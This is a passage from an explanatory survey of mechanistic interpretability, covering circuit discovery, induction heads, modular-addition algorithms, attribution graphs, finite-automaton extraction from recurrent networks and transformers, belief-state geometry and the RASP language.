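Two forward passes give the activations, and one backward pass gives the slopes for all the edges at once. The estimate is good if the metric is roughly linear between the two activations. Suppose instead that the metric equals a head's activation up to 1 and stays at 1 above that, and that the activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. A real patch lowers the metric from 1 to 0, but the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. A later version, EAP-IG, averages the slope over points between the two activations. Here the average is 1/3, and multiplying it by the activation difference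 of 3 gives the correct drop of 1.

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) uses gradient descent to learn a mask over all the edges at once. In CodeLlama-13B, a circuit with 0.04% of the edges matched the model's performance on the chosen task, but researchers still have to explain what each edge does. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) investigates how circuits vary with the prompts, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) finds that circuits' faithfulness scores depend on how researchers run the ablation.

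### Reading attention heads from their weights

For attention heads, we can learn a good deal without running any prompts. If W_Q and W_K are a head's query and key matrices, the match score between positions *i* and *j* is

(W_Q *h*ᵢ) · (W_K *h*ⱼ) = *h*ᵢᵀ W_QK *h*ⱼ, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

The head uses the resulting attention weights *a*ⱼ to add the sum of *a*ⱼ W_OV *h*ⱼ to the stream, where W_OV is the value matrix followed by the output matrix. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) explains that the query-key part determines where to attend and the output-value part determines what information to move.

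In the first layer, *h* is little more than a token's own vector, so we can put every pair of tokens through W_QK to see which pairs a head will match, and every token through W_OV to see which tokens' scores it raises. If attending to a token mostly raises that token's own score, the head copies.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* used this approach to explain how a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs continues repeated text. Given A B C A B, it predicts C, using two heads:

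1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends one position back. At C, it adds the vector W_OV¹ *e*_B, which records that B came before. (The superscript gives the layer, and *e*_B is the token vector for B.)
2. An induction head in the second layer forms a query from the second B and finds the position with the matching record, which is C.
3. The induction head's output-value matrix copies C into the prediction.

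For step 2 to work, the match score *e*_xᵀ W_QK² W_OV¹ *e*_y must be high when x and y are the same token and low when they differ. We can check this for the whole vocabulary by multiplying the matrices. The mechanism therefore comes close to a rule with variables: find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it, regardless of what the tokens mean.

Barez and colleagues report that disabling induction heads in small attention-only models reduces the models' ability to learn from earlier text. These heads appear abruptly during training, just as that ability improves sharply. In larger models, the mechanism is more complicated.

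### From tokens to variables and back

An induction head matches particular tokens, so it can't by itself complete a pattern whose tokens are all new. Suppose a prompt contains the made-up words "dax wug dax" and "fep zol fep", which follow the pattern ABA, and then "mip tor". The right continuation is "mip", although neither "mip" nor "tor" appears in the earlier examples. If the pattern were ABB, the right continuation would be "tor".

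In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Campbell and colleagues studied this task and found three groups of heads that each carry out one step. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads use the relations between tokens to mark each one as A or B. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads predict whether A or B comes next. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word that the predicted variable stands for in the current line.

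Patching can test whether a head carries a variable or only the word that fills it. For example, one prompt follows the rule ABA and ends in "mip tor", while another follows the rule ABB and ends in "tor mip". The answer to both is "mip", but it is A in the first prompt and B in the second. If a head carries only the word, copying its output from the first prompt to the second should change nothing. If it carries the variable, the model should predict A in the second prompt and answer "tor". Yang and colleagues used comparisons like this to find the heads, then disabled them to check that the model relied on them.

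This is some of the most direct evidence that a language model operates on something like variables. The mechanism resembles Fodor and Pylyshyn's rule for turning A&B into A, which works whatever the letters stand for. But the task is very simple. A is always the first word in a line, so a label such as "same as the first word" would work as well as a general-purpose variable. The results don't show whether the same heads could handle a rule with several nested variables.

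### Modular addition

Researchers have come closest to extracting a complete algorithm from networks trained on modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers on this task in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the network had to give the remainder of *a* + *b* after division by 113. Such networks first memorise the training examples and only much later suddenly start answering new ones correctly, which researchers call grokking.

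Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network turns addition into rotation around a circle. A 12-hour clock shows how this works. To add 9 and 5:

1. Place each number at an angle of 30 degrees per hour, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 at 150. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine.
2. Add the angles, using cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching formula for the sine. The total is 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.
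3. Score every possible answer *c* by the cosine of the angle between it and the total. The answer 2 scores 1, and its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87.

The margin between 1 and 0.87 is small, and for 113 numbers on one slow circle it would be below 0.002. The network widens the margin by using several circles, on which the numbers advance at different speeds. If we add a second circle at 150 degrees per hour, the neighbours score −0.87 on it, for a total of 0. The correct answer then scores 2, and the best wrong answer scores 1. In general, the score for *c* is the sum of cos(ω(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over several frequencies ω. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) also gives this form.

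Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this algorithm. The weights and activations showed a few strong frequencies, and removing individual frequencies had the effects expected from the algorithm. They also used the algorithm to measure how much of the rotation mechanism had formed at each stage of training. The mechanism grew gradually while test performance was still poor, and grokking came later, when training removed the memorised answers. This result is important because few circuit analyses explain anything beyond the behaviour they started from.

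### The clock and the pizza

In 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported that small changes to the architecture lead to a different algorithm. They called the rotation method the "clock" and the other one the "pizza". The pizza method skips the multiplications in step 2 and simply adds the two points:

(cos ω*a* + cos ω*b*, sin ω*a* + sin ω*b*)

On the 12-hour clock, adding the points for 9 and 5 gives a point in the direction of 7, halfway between them. Adding the points for 3 and 11, which also sum to 14, gives a point in the direction of 1, on the opposite side. Later layers therefore have to treat opposite directions as the same answer. The method fails for pairs such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, whose points cancel out even though the first pair sums to 8 and the second to 10. The network needs other circles, with other speeds, to tell such pairs apart.

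If both methods occur, then a network's behaviour on the task doesn't determine its algorithm. But in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reanalysed two of Zhong and colleagues' models and found the pizza pattern in both. They analysed all the neurons that share a frequency as a group, not one at a time. In each model, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in these neurons' inputs. Plotted in those dimensions, the inputs formed the disc that comes from adding points on a circle. The neurons in both models also responded most strongly when *a* was close to *b*, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the pizza method.

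Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also proved that, if the neurons' waves meet certain symmetry conditions, the first layer must either add the points for *a* and *b* or keep them separate. They found that these conditions almost always hold across many trained networks. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

The networks still use waves of several frequencies, and the final scores can still have the form in step 3. The account of how the network combines the two numbers has changed. Evidence from weights, activations and ablations had all seemed to support the original account, so even a thorough analysis can get an intermediate step wrong.

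*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that, at a higher level, both kinds of model approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after several divisions. In a network that adds modulo 59, neurons with frequency 15 respond to numbers about 59/15 = 3.93 apart. They narrow the answer down to roughly every fourth number, and groups of neurons with other frequencies rule out the remaining wrong answers.

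*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that modular multiplication looked much messier because researchers had analysed it with a Fourier transform suited to addition. The network turns multiplication into addition, as logarithms do. Modulo 7, for example, every nonzero number is a power of 3. Since 2 = 3² and 4 = 3⁴, we can multiply them by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁶, or 1. The network's structure shows up as waves in these exponents rather than in the numbers themselves.

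### Attribution graphs

These methods work for one well-defined task at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) introduced a method for tracing how a language model produces a particular token on almost any prompt. The method produces an attribution graph, whose main nodes are features and whose edges are the effects of features on each other.

The first step was to build a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder takes the place of the MLPs. For an 18-layer test model, the replacement with the largest transcoder had the same top prediction as the original on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

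To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error terms for the differences between the real MLP outputs and the transcoder's. They also fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but this isn't evidence that the transcoder is accurate, because the error terms would make up the difference even if it were very bad.

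With these values fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. For instance, a feature that promotes "Austin" might receive 3 from features for Texas, 2 from features for naming a capital, and 0.5 from error terms, for a total of 5.5. Ameisen and colleagues then remove the less important nodes, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. They group similar features by hand.

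Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku using a transcoder with 30 million features. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". It also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin. To test the Texas step, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

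They also asked Haiku to continue a poem after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its next line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing them, or adding features for a different word, changed the probability of the last word, but only when done at the line break. They found such features in about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, either the model didn't plan ahead or the transcoder didn't capture the planning.

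These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases their explanations covered only a small part of the mechanism.

### Addition in a language model

Ameisen and colleagues used the same method to see how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the sum, another works out its last digit, and together they give 95. A feature on the second path responds to any pair of numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5.

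Features like this one work as entries in a lookup table, and there is a mathematical reason to expect them. Before its threshold, a feature that reads two numbers separately has an input of the form *u*(*a*) + *v*(*b*). If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both inputs are positive. The inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 add up to the same total, so at least one of them must be positive too, and the feature also responds to a pair that doesn't sum to 5. No single feature can therefore respond to all pairs that sum to 5 and to no others, so the network needs an intermediate step.

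When the team suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place and kept the tens digit. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although by the same reasoning the answer would be 92. The separation into paths looks fairly well supported, but the details look less so.

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied the number vectors directly and reached a different description. They found evidence that language models place numbers on a helix and add them with a trigonometric method much like the clock. In an August 2025 report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations conclude that transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures. A transcoder is trained to rebuild the outputs from few features, but not to keep related numbers in a regular arrangement, so it may turn one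 general procedure into many special cases.

The report also compares attribution graphs to execution traces. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Extracting a general algorithm requires comparing many prompts.

### How well the graphs match the model

A graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested its predictions by changing features in the original model. The graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of removing the first feature, which is good enough to make the graphs useful for generating hypotheses. They also made the same changes in both models. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the differences grew considerably over further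 layers.

Some of the simplicity comes from the method. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed this path into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but misrepresents the original model if that model builds up the signal over several layers.

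Error terms can also hide the mechanism. Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the team couldn't trace why.

The original graphs couldn't explain attention either, because they took the attention weights as given. In the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph showed only that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" had occurred before. It didn't show why the model attended to the earlier "Sally", which the two-head induction circuit explains. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem by writing the residual stream at the query and key positions as sums of features. Multiplying out *h*ᵢᵀ W_QK *h*ⱼ then gives one term for each pair of features, and the largest terms show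 why a head attends where it does.

For "Aunt Sally", the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from what these heads could match, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. In small models, the induction circuit matches tokens regardless of their meaning. Haiku's version seems to depend partly on meaning, so it is less like a formal rule. It also involves many more heads, and the team had to intervene on 3 to 10% of Haiku's heads.

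They used the same technique on a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The original graph showed only that Haiku answered "B" because it had attended to option B. With the new analysis, they found attention heads that attend to the option where a "correct answer" feature is active, which here was 1945. They confirmed this by suppressing the feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one.

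### Replications and extensions

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) made the method available for open models. By August, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the public platform Neuronpedia. Several groups reproduced many of the original findings, but the behaviours were often less striking because the groups used smaller models.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* re-examined how GPT-2 Small predicts the end year of a span within a century, a task for which earlier researchers had found neurons that promote years above the starting year. Goodfire built a graph from one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and then tested its main features on about 100 starting years. The most influential feature promoted large numbers whatever the starting year was, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year ended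 in 90. Another was active only for starting years ending in 06 to 14. The features were relevant to the task, but they looked more like a collection of special cases than a comparison of two numbers. It's unclear how much of this comes from GPT-2 and how much from the transcoder or from building the graph on a single prompt.

Other papers have changed what the graph describes. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traces only the differences between a base model and a version trained to reason. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that process both images and text. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to image generators and finds that influence shifts from the text to the developing image during generation. Two related models showed the same shift, but it was weaker in one. In that model, edits based on the graph still destroyed a third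 of the objects.

The transcoder may not be necessary. Arora and colleagues traced circuits directly through MLP neurons and found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. This avoids the risk that the replacement works differently from the original, but researchers still have to interpret the 100 neurons.

### Training networks with smaller circuits

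Another option is to train a network so that its circuits are easier to find. Barez and colleagues describe a method by Gao and colleagues that sets most of a transformer's weights to zero. After each training step, the method keeps only the largest weights in each matrix, gradually keeping fewer as training continues. In the sparsest models, fewer than 1% of the weights remain, so each neuron receives input from only a few others.

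The circuits for particular tasks become much smaller, and two tests support them. Replacing a circuit's activations with their averages destroys the behaviour, but doing the same to everything outside the circuit preserves it.

At a fixed size, a sparser model has simpler circuits but performs worse. A larger sparse model can match a smaller one's performance with smaller circuits. But training sparse models takes much more computation than usual, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models are also different networks from the dense models that people use, so a circuit found in a sparse model is only a hypothesis about a dense one.

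## Extracting finite automata from sequence models

We can describe a sequence model by the information it must retain after each symbol, rather than by tracing its circuits. If it only has to distinguish finitely many situations, a finite automaton may be able to reproduce its behaviour.

A deterministic finite automaton consists of a finite set of states, an alphabet of input symbols, a table of the next state for every state and symbol, a start state, and a set of accepting states. It accepts a string if it ends in an accepting state after reading it. A Moore machine is similar, but its states can have outputs other than "accept" or "reject".

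A simple finite automaton can track whether the number of 1s read so far in a binary string is odd. It has two states, *even* and *odd*. It starts in *even* and accepts if it finishes in *odd*. A 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 switches it. On 1011, the machine moves through *odd*, *odd*, *even* and *odd*, so it accepts. Its four transitions cover strings of every length, whereas a list of the right answers for all strings of up to ten symbols would need 2,047 entries.

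### Dividing the activation space

A recurrent network computes each new activation vector from the previous one and the next symbol, *h*ₜ = f(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ). This resembles an automaton's transition table, except that *h* can take infinitely many values. In the early 1990s, Giles, Omlin and others extracted automata by treating nearby vectors as the same state. This method, state clustering, has four steps:

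1. Run the network on many strings and save the vector after each symbol.
2. Divide the activation space into regions, either by cutting each dimension into equal intervals or by grouping the vectors around a chosen number of centres.
3. Treat each region as a state, and record which region the network moves to on each symbol and whether it accepts there.
4. Minimise the result by merging states that no continuation can tell apart.

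Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, report that this kind of extraction worked very well on small artificial languages. They also cite a theoretical reason to expect it to work. Casey proved in 1996 that if a recurrent network robustly learns a regular language (one that a finite automaton can recognise), its activation space must be organised to match the automaton.

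The regions are hard to choose in advance. If they are too coarse, a single region contains vectors that behave differently on later input, and the same symbol seems to lead to two different states. Finer regions avoid this but quickly become too numerous, since even two intervals per dimension give 2⁵⁰ regions for a network with 50 dimensions. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) tried this approach on networks trained on ten-state automata. After 1,000 seconds, the extracted machines were still incomplete and often had over 60,000 states.

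Ginn and colleagues split any coarse region that has conflicting transitions. They extract transducers, which are automata that produce output as they read input, for tasks such as turning "run" into "runs". Their transducer for Akan was 97.5% accurate, compared with 100% for a handwritten one, but for Ingrian the figures were 43.8% and 92.9%. They also changed the networks' training to make the states easier to separate. This suits their aim of building fast transducers but makes their success weaker evidence about ordinary networks.

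### Learning the machine by asking questions

Weiss and colleagues avoid choosing the regions in advance by using L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton from a "teacher", here the trained network, that can answer whether it accepts a given string and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher must supply a counterexample.

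L* records the answers in a table. Each row is a string the network has read, each column is a continuation, and each cell shows whether the network accepts the string followed by the continuation. L* treats strings with identical rows as the same state until it finds a continuation that the network accepts after one string but not the other.

Suppose the network accepts strings in which the number of 1s is a multiple of three. L* starts with the empty string as its only state and the empty continuation as its only column:

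1. The network accepts the empty string and 0 but rejects 1. The row for 1 matches no existing state, so 1 becomes a second state.
2. The network rejects 10 and 11, so both rows match the row for 1. Every transition now leads to a known state, and L* proposes a two-state machine that accepts only strings without any 1s.
3. This machine is wrong, and the teacher returns the counterexample 111. L* adds the continuation 1 as a column, which separates 11 from 1, because the network accepts 111 but rejects 11.
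4. The string 11 becomes a third state. The rows for 110 and 111 match existing states, so L* proposes a three-state machine, which is correct.

| String so far | Then nothing | Then 1 | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject | 0 |
| 1 | reject | reject | 1 |
| 11 | reject | accept | 2 |
| 0 | accept | reject | 0 |
| 10 | reject | reject | 1 |
| 110 | reject | accept | 2 |
| 111 | accept | reject | 0 |

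A network can easily classify a string, but it can't directly check whether a whole automaton matches it. To test the automaton proposed by L*, Weiss and colleagues therefore build a second, rougher one by dividing the network's activation space, starting with a single region. They explore the two automata in parallel, and any string they reach that the L* automaton classifies differently from the network is a counterexample.

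They may also find that two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the L* machine. Since L* never proposes redundant states, some continuation must separate those two states. They append it to both strings and run the extended strings through the network. If the L* machine disagrees with the network on either one, they have a counterexample. Otherwise the region was too coarse, and they split it.

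Every counterexample is therefore a real disagreement with the network, and every state in the final machine reflects a difference in the network's outputs. But the two machines can agree with each other without matching the network. On the kind of ten-state task on which the grid had failed, the extracted machines usually had 10 or 11 states and agreed with the networks on over 99% of strings, including strings of 1,000 symbols.

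L* needs a finite alphabet. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) handles numerical inputs by labelling transitions with intervals, such as 0 to 10. The method arranges recorded runs of a network into a tree and merges states whose activation vectors point in similar directions. The resulting lattice automata matched the networks perfectly on seven test languages, but, as with state clustering, the researcher has to choose the intervals and the threshold for merging.

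### Errors behind perfect scores

Extraction also revealed errors that ordinary testing had missed. Weiss and colleagues trained one network to recognise balanced brackets with letters mixed in, and it classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Most counterexamples only extended the extracted machine to one more level of nesting, but one was an unbalanced string that the network accepted, an error that random sampling never found.

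Another network learned to recognise simple email addresses and classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the search found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net" and "2hs.net". The extraction failed, however, because the 134-state automaton that L* produced after about three minutes did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what this network had learned. The method can therefore find errors even when it can't produce a readable automaton.

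### States that merge during training

These methods examine networks after training, so they don't explain why a network trained on short strings would learn a finite machine. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, studied this with the odd-or-even task. They trained a recurrent network with 100 units on all strings of up to ten symbols, and its error also fell to zero on test strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

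They extracted an automaton after each pass through the training data, treating two vectors as the same state if the distance between them was below 1% of the activations' standard deviation. The automaton had only a few states at first, then grew into a tree with a separate branch for every training string, which amounts to memorising the answers. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge until the automaton was finite, and the error then fell on strings of every length at once.

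While the automaton is a tree, training doesn't determine what happens after the tenth symbol. Once every transition leads back to an existing state, the automaton's outputs are fixed for strings of any length. The final automaton had many more than two states, but minimising it produced the *even*/*odd* machine.

The explanation for the merging is that a network's output changes smoothly with its activations. Suppose two strings should have the same output now and after every continuation, and the network is already right about one of them. Moving the other string's vector closer to the first makes its output more accurate too, so gradient descent tends to pull the vectors together. In a simplified model of two nearby vectors, van Rossem and Saxe found that they merge only if the strings agree on all future outputs and

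C < N · Gⁿ⁻ᵐ

Here N is the number of continuations in the training data, G is the factor by which the untrained network shrinks distances at each step (less than 1), *m* is the length of the shorter string, *n* is the length of the shortest continuation, and C is an unknown constant. Merging therefore requires enough data, small initial weights and long enough strings. The experiments matched these predictions. All 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every future output. With too little data or larger initial weights, the network still fitted the training strings but did no better than chance on strings of 100 symbols.

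The average distance between the vectors kept growing, so the merging wasn't just a result of them all moving closer together. Randomly generated automata with up to seven states gave similar results. These results are good evidence that simple recurrent networks can generalise by forming a finite machine, but the theory ignores interactions among more than two vectors and explains little about transformers.

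### Extracting automata from transformers

A transformer has no single vector that it updates after each symbol, so researchers have to decide what counts as its state. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) approximates the transformer with a continuous-state machine and then applies L* to that machine. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, object that this aligns the automaton with the approximating machine rather than the transformer. They instead use the transformer's activations just before the final matrix.

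Researchers trained one-layer transformers on strings of 32 symbols from several simple languages. For six of the languages, they recovered exactly the right automaton in 17 of 18 runs. They also found that a transformer can learn the wrong language and still get a perfect score on a common measure, because the measure checks only whether the model accepts valid strings.

The odd-or-even task was the exception. The transformers learned it only for short strings, and near the end of strings of 100 symbols they were right 46% of the time, which is about chance. The extracted machines matched the transformers' answers there only about half the time on average, although two of the three extractions had finished normally within a quarter of a second. L* extraction can therefore return, without warning, a machine that doesn't describe the network.

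A transformer can get around this limitation by writing down the state after each step. It can then compute the next state from just the latest written state and the next input symbol. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du et al., 2025) trained transformers to do this on tasks with 60 states. Activation patching showed that MLPs in late layers do most of the computation. Zhang and colleagues could match 90% of the last layer's neurons to a particular next state. In the odd-or-even task, for example, a neuron for *odd* would be active for "*even*, then 1" and "*odd*, then 0".

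This links an automaton to specific parts of a network, which L* extraction doesn't do. But the training text included the correct sequence of states, so the experiment doesn't show that a transformer would discover the states by itself.

### Probabilities over hidden states

A language model outputs probabilities, which an automaton that only accepts or rejects can't describe. A weighted automaton attaches a number to each transition. To score a string, it multiplies the numbers along each possible path and adds the products. A hidden Markov model is a common special case, in which each number is the probability of producing a particular token and moving to a particular hidden state.

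*Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines clustering with an extended version of the L* algorithm to extract state machines with probabilistic transitions from robot demonstrations. The states correspond to phases such as reaching and grasping, but the state machine supplies only a rough action, which a neural network has to correct.

An observer who knows how a hidden Markov process works, but sees only its tokens, can't always tell which hidden state it is in. The best the observer can do is keep a probability for each state and update these probabilities after every token. If η is the list of probabilities and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the matrix of transition probabilities for token *x*, the update is

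η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

Suppose a process repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random 0 or 1. Its three hidden states are "0 comes next", "1 comes next" and "a random digit comes next", and an observer starts by giving each a probability of 1/3. If the observer sees a 1, that digit was either the fixed 1 (probability 1/3) or a random digit that happened to be 1 (probability 1/6). Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a probability of 2/3 that a random digit comes next and 1/3 that a 0 comes next. If the observer then sees another 1, the second 1 must have been the random digit, so the next token is certainly 0.

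With three hidden states, each list of probabilities is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, predicted that the activations of a transformer trained on such a process would have the same geometry as these points. They trained a transformer on the output of a process whose points form a fractal, then fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64-entry residual stream to the triangle. The mapped activations formed the fractal, including activations that they hadn't used to fit the map. When they shuffled which point belonged to which input and fitted the map again, the mapped activations collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

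This information can go beyond what the transformer needs to predict the next token. In another process, many of the observer's 36 possible sets of probabilities lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between these sets closely (R² of 0.95) and distances between next-token predictions much less well (0.31). Shai and colleagues had to combine activations from all the layers to recover the geometry here. The linear map is a probe, so these results show only that the probabilities are present. They are still more convincing than most probing results, because the theory predicted a very specific shape.

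Researchers have since studied how a transformer computes this geometry and whether it scales. The belief update processes tokens one at a time, while attention processes earlier positions in parallel. In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues interpret attention as moving information within the space of probabilities to build the predicted geometry.

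In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on tokens that each combined the outputs of five independent processes. Tracking every combination of the processes' states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes only ten. The transformers learned to track them separately, with 95% of the variance in 11 dimensions. Even when random noise made separate tracking less accurate, they learned it first and added dimensions only later. The separate representation can be written as a tensor product representation in which each process is a role and the probabilities for its states are the filler.

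Evidence from a real language model is much weaker. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of SAE entries whose combined activity forms a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. In 5 of 13 candidate groups, position within this shape predicted the next token better than any single entry did. None of three randomly assembled groups passed this test, but all three would fail about 29% of the time even if candidate groups were no more likely to pass than random ones. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

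### Does the observer create the machine?

In 1993, Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that state clustering can produce a finite machine even when the network doesn't implement one. In automata theory, two states are equivalent only if they lead to the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. State clustering merges vectors that are close together, but these don't necessarily lead to the same outputs.

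One of Kolen's examples is a number that doubles at each step and drops its whole-number part. The output is A below 1/3, B between 1/3 and 2/3, and C above 2/3. Starting from 0.30 gives A, B, A, B, C, B, while starting from 0.31 gives A, B, A, B, C, C. The small difference doubles at every step until the outputs diverge. Making the regions a thousand times narrower delays the divergence by only about ten steps. However finely we divide the space, some regions will contain points with different futures, so the extracted machine will seem to move at random although the system is deterministic. Kolen also showed that in a recurrent network with three units, a thousand starting points within a radius of 0.01 eventually spread over the whole range of states that the network visits.

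Kolen's other argument is that the observer's choice of regions can determine what kind of machine the system appears to be. If we observe a dot on a spinning wheel at regular intervals and record only whether it is on the left or the right, each rotation gives a run of *r*s followed by a run of *l*s, with lengths that differ by at most one. Across wheels of every speed, these runs can be arbitrarily long. A finite automaton can't check that their lengths match, because it can't count without limit, so we need a more powerful machine with a stack. If we divide the same wheels into three regions instead, each rotation gives three matching runs, and even a stack is not enough.

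This example is weaker than it first appears, because the unlimited counting comes from pooling wheels of different speeds. A single wheel produces at most three kinds of run pair with two regions, and at most seven kinds of triple with three regions. But the example still shows that the complexity of an extracted machine can come from how we observe a system. Kolen accepts that this matters little to an engineer who only wants a working automaton and will throw the network away. Das and Mozer instead built clustering into the network's training, which changes the network rather than explaining an ordinary one.

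L* extraction answers much of the first argument because it uses Kolen's own definition of a state, which separates two strings when the network treats some continuation of them differently, however close their vectors are. The regions only help to find counterexamples. If the network recognises a regular language and the search finds every disagreement, the result is the unique smallest automaton for that language, whatever regions we started with. A network with chaotic dynamics should keep producing counterexamples until time runs out. The search can also stop too early, as it did with the transformers on the odd-or-even task.

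The argument about observation still applies to the choice of outputs. A classifier itself outputs "accept" or "reject", but for a language model the researcher has to decide which differences in its probabilities count as different outputs. L* tests only a network's behaviour, so networks with different internal mechanisms can yield the same automaton.

State merging provides some of the internal evidence that L* lacks. In the recurrent networks, training pulled together the vectors with the same future. These networks also answered correctly on strings of up to 10,000 symbols, so hidden differences were probably not growing as in Kolen's examples. The researcher still has to choose the threshold for merging, and this choice matters more for transformers. When van Rossem and Saxe counted states in a transformer trained on modular subtraction, a much larger threshold gave one state, and a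 much smaller one gave as many states as there were inputs.

A finite automaton may be the wrong thing to extract from some networks. The fractal process has only three hidden states, but an observer's probabilities for those states can take infinitely many values. A finite machine can therefore only approximate them, and its size depends on how much error we accept.

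## Extracting programs and equations

A finite automaton suits a recurrent network because both update a state after each symbol. A transformer handles all positions in parallel and passes them through a fixed number of layers, so a short program that operates on whole sequences describes it more naturally.

### A programming language for transformers

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed a language for such programs, called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). A RASP program starts with two sequences, the input tokens and their positions. It builds new sequences of the same length using three main kinds of operation:

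- An element-wise operation computes a value at each position from other values at that position, as an MLP does.
- Select compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition, such as "equal" or "no later than". The result resembles an attention pattern.
- Aggregate averages the values at the marked positions, as an attention head does.

This program computes what share of the tokens so far are the letter x:

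```
is_x  = 1 if token is "x", else 0
so_far = select(positions no later than this one)
share = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

On the input "xacx", it works as follows.

| Token | is_x | Values it averages | share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| x | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |

A RASP program needs only one select and one aggregate to reverse a word. For each position, the select marks the position equally far from the other end, and the aggregate copies the letter from there. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A RASP program therefore also gives an upper bound on the number of layers and heads a task needs.

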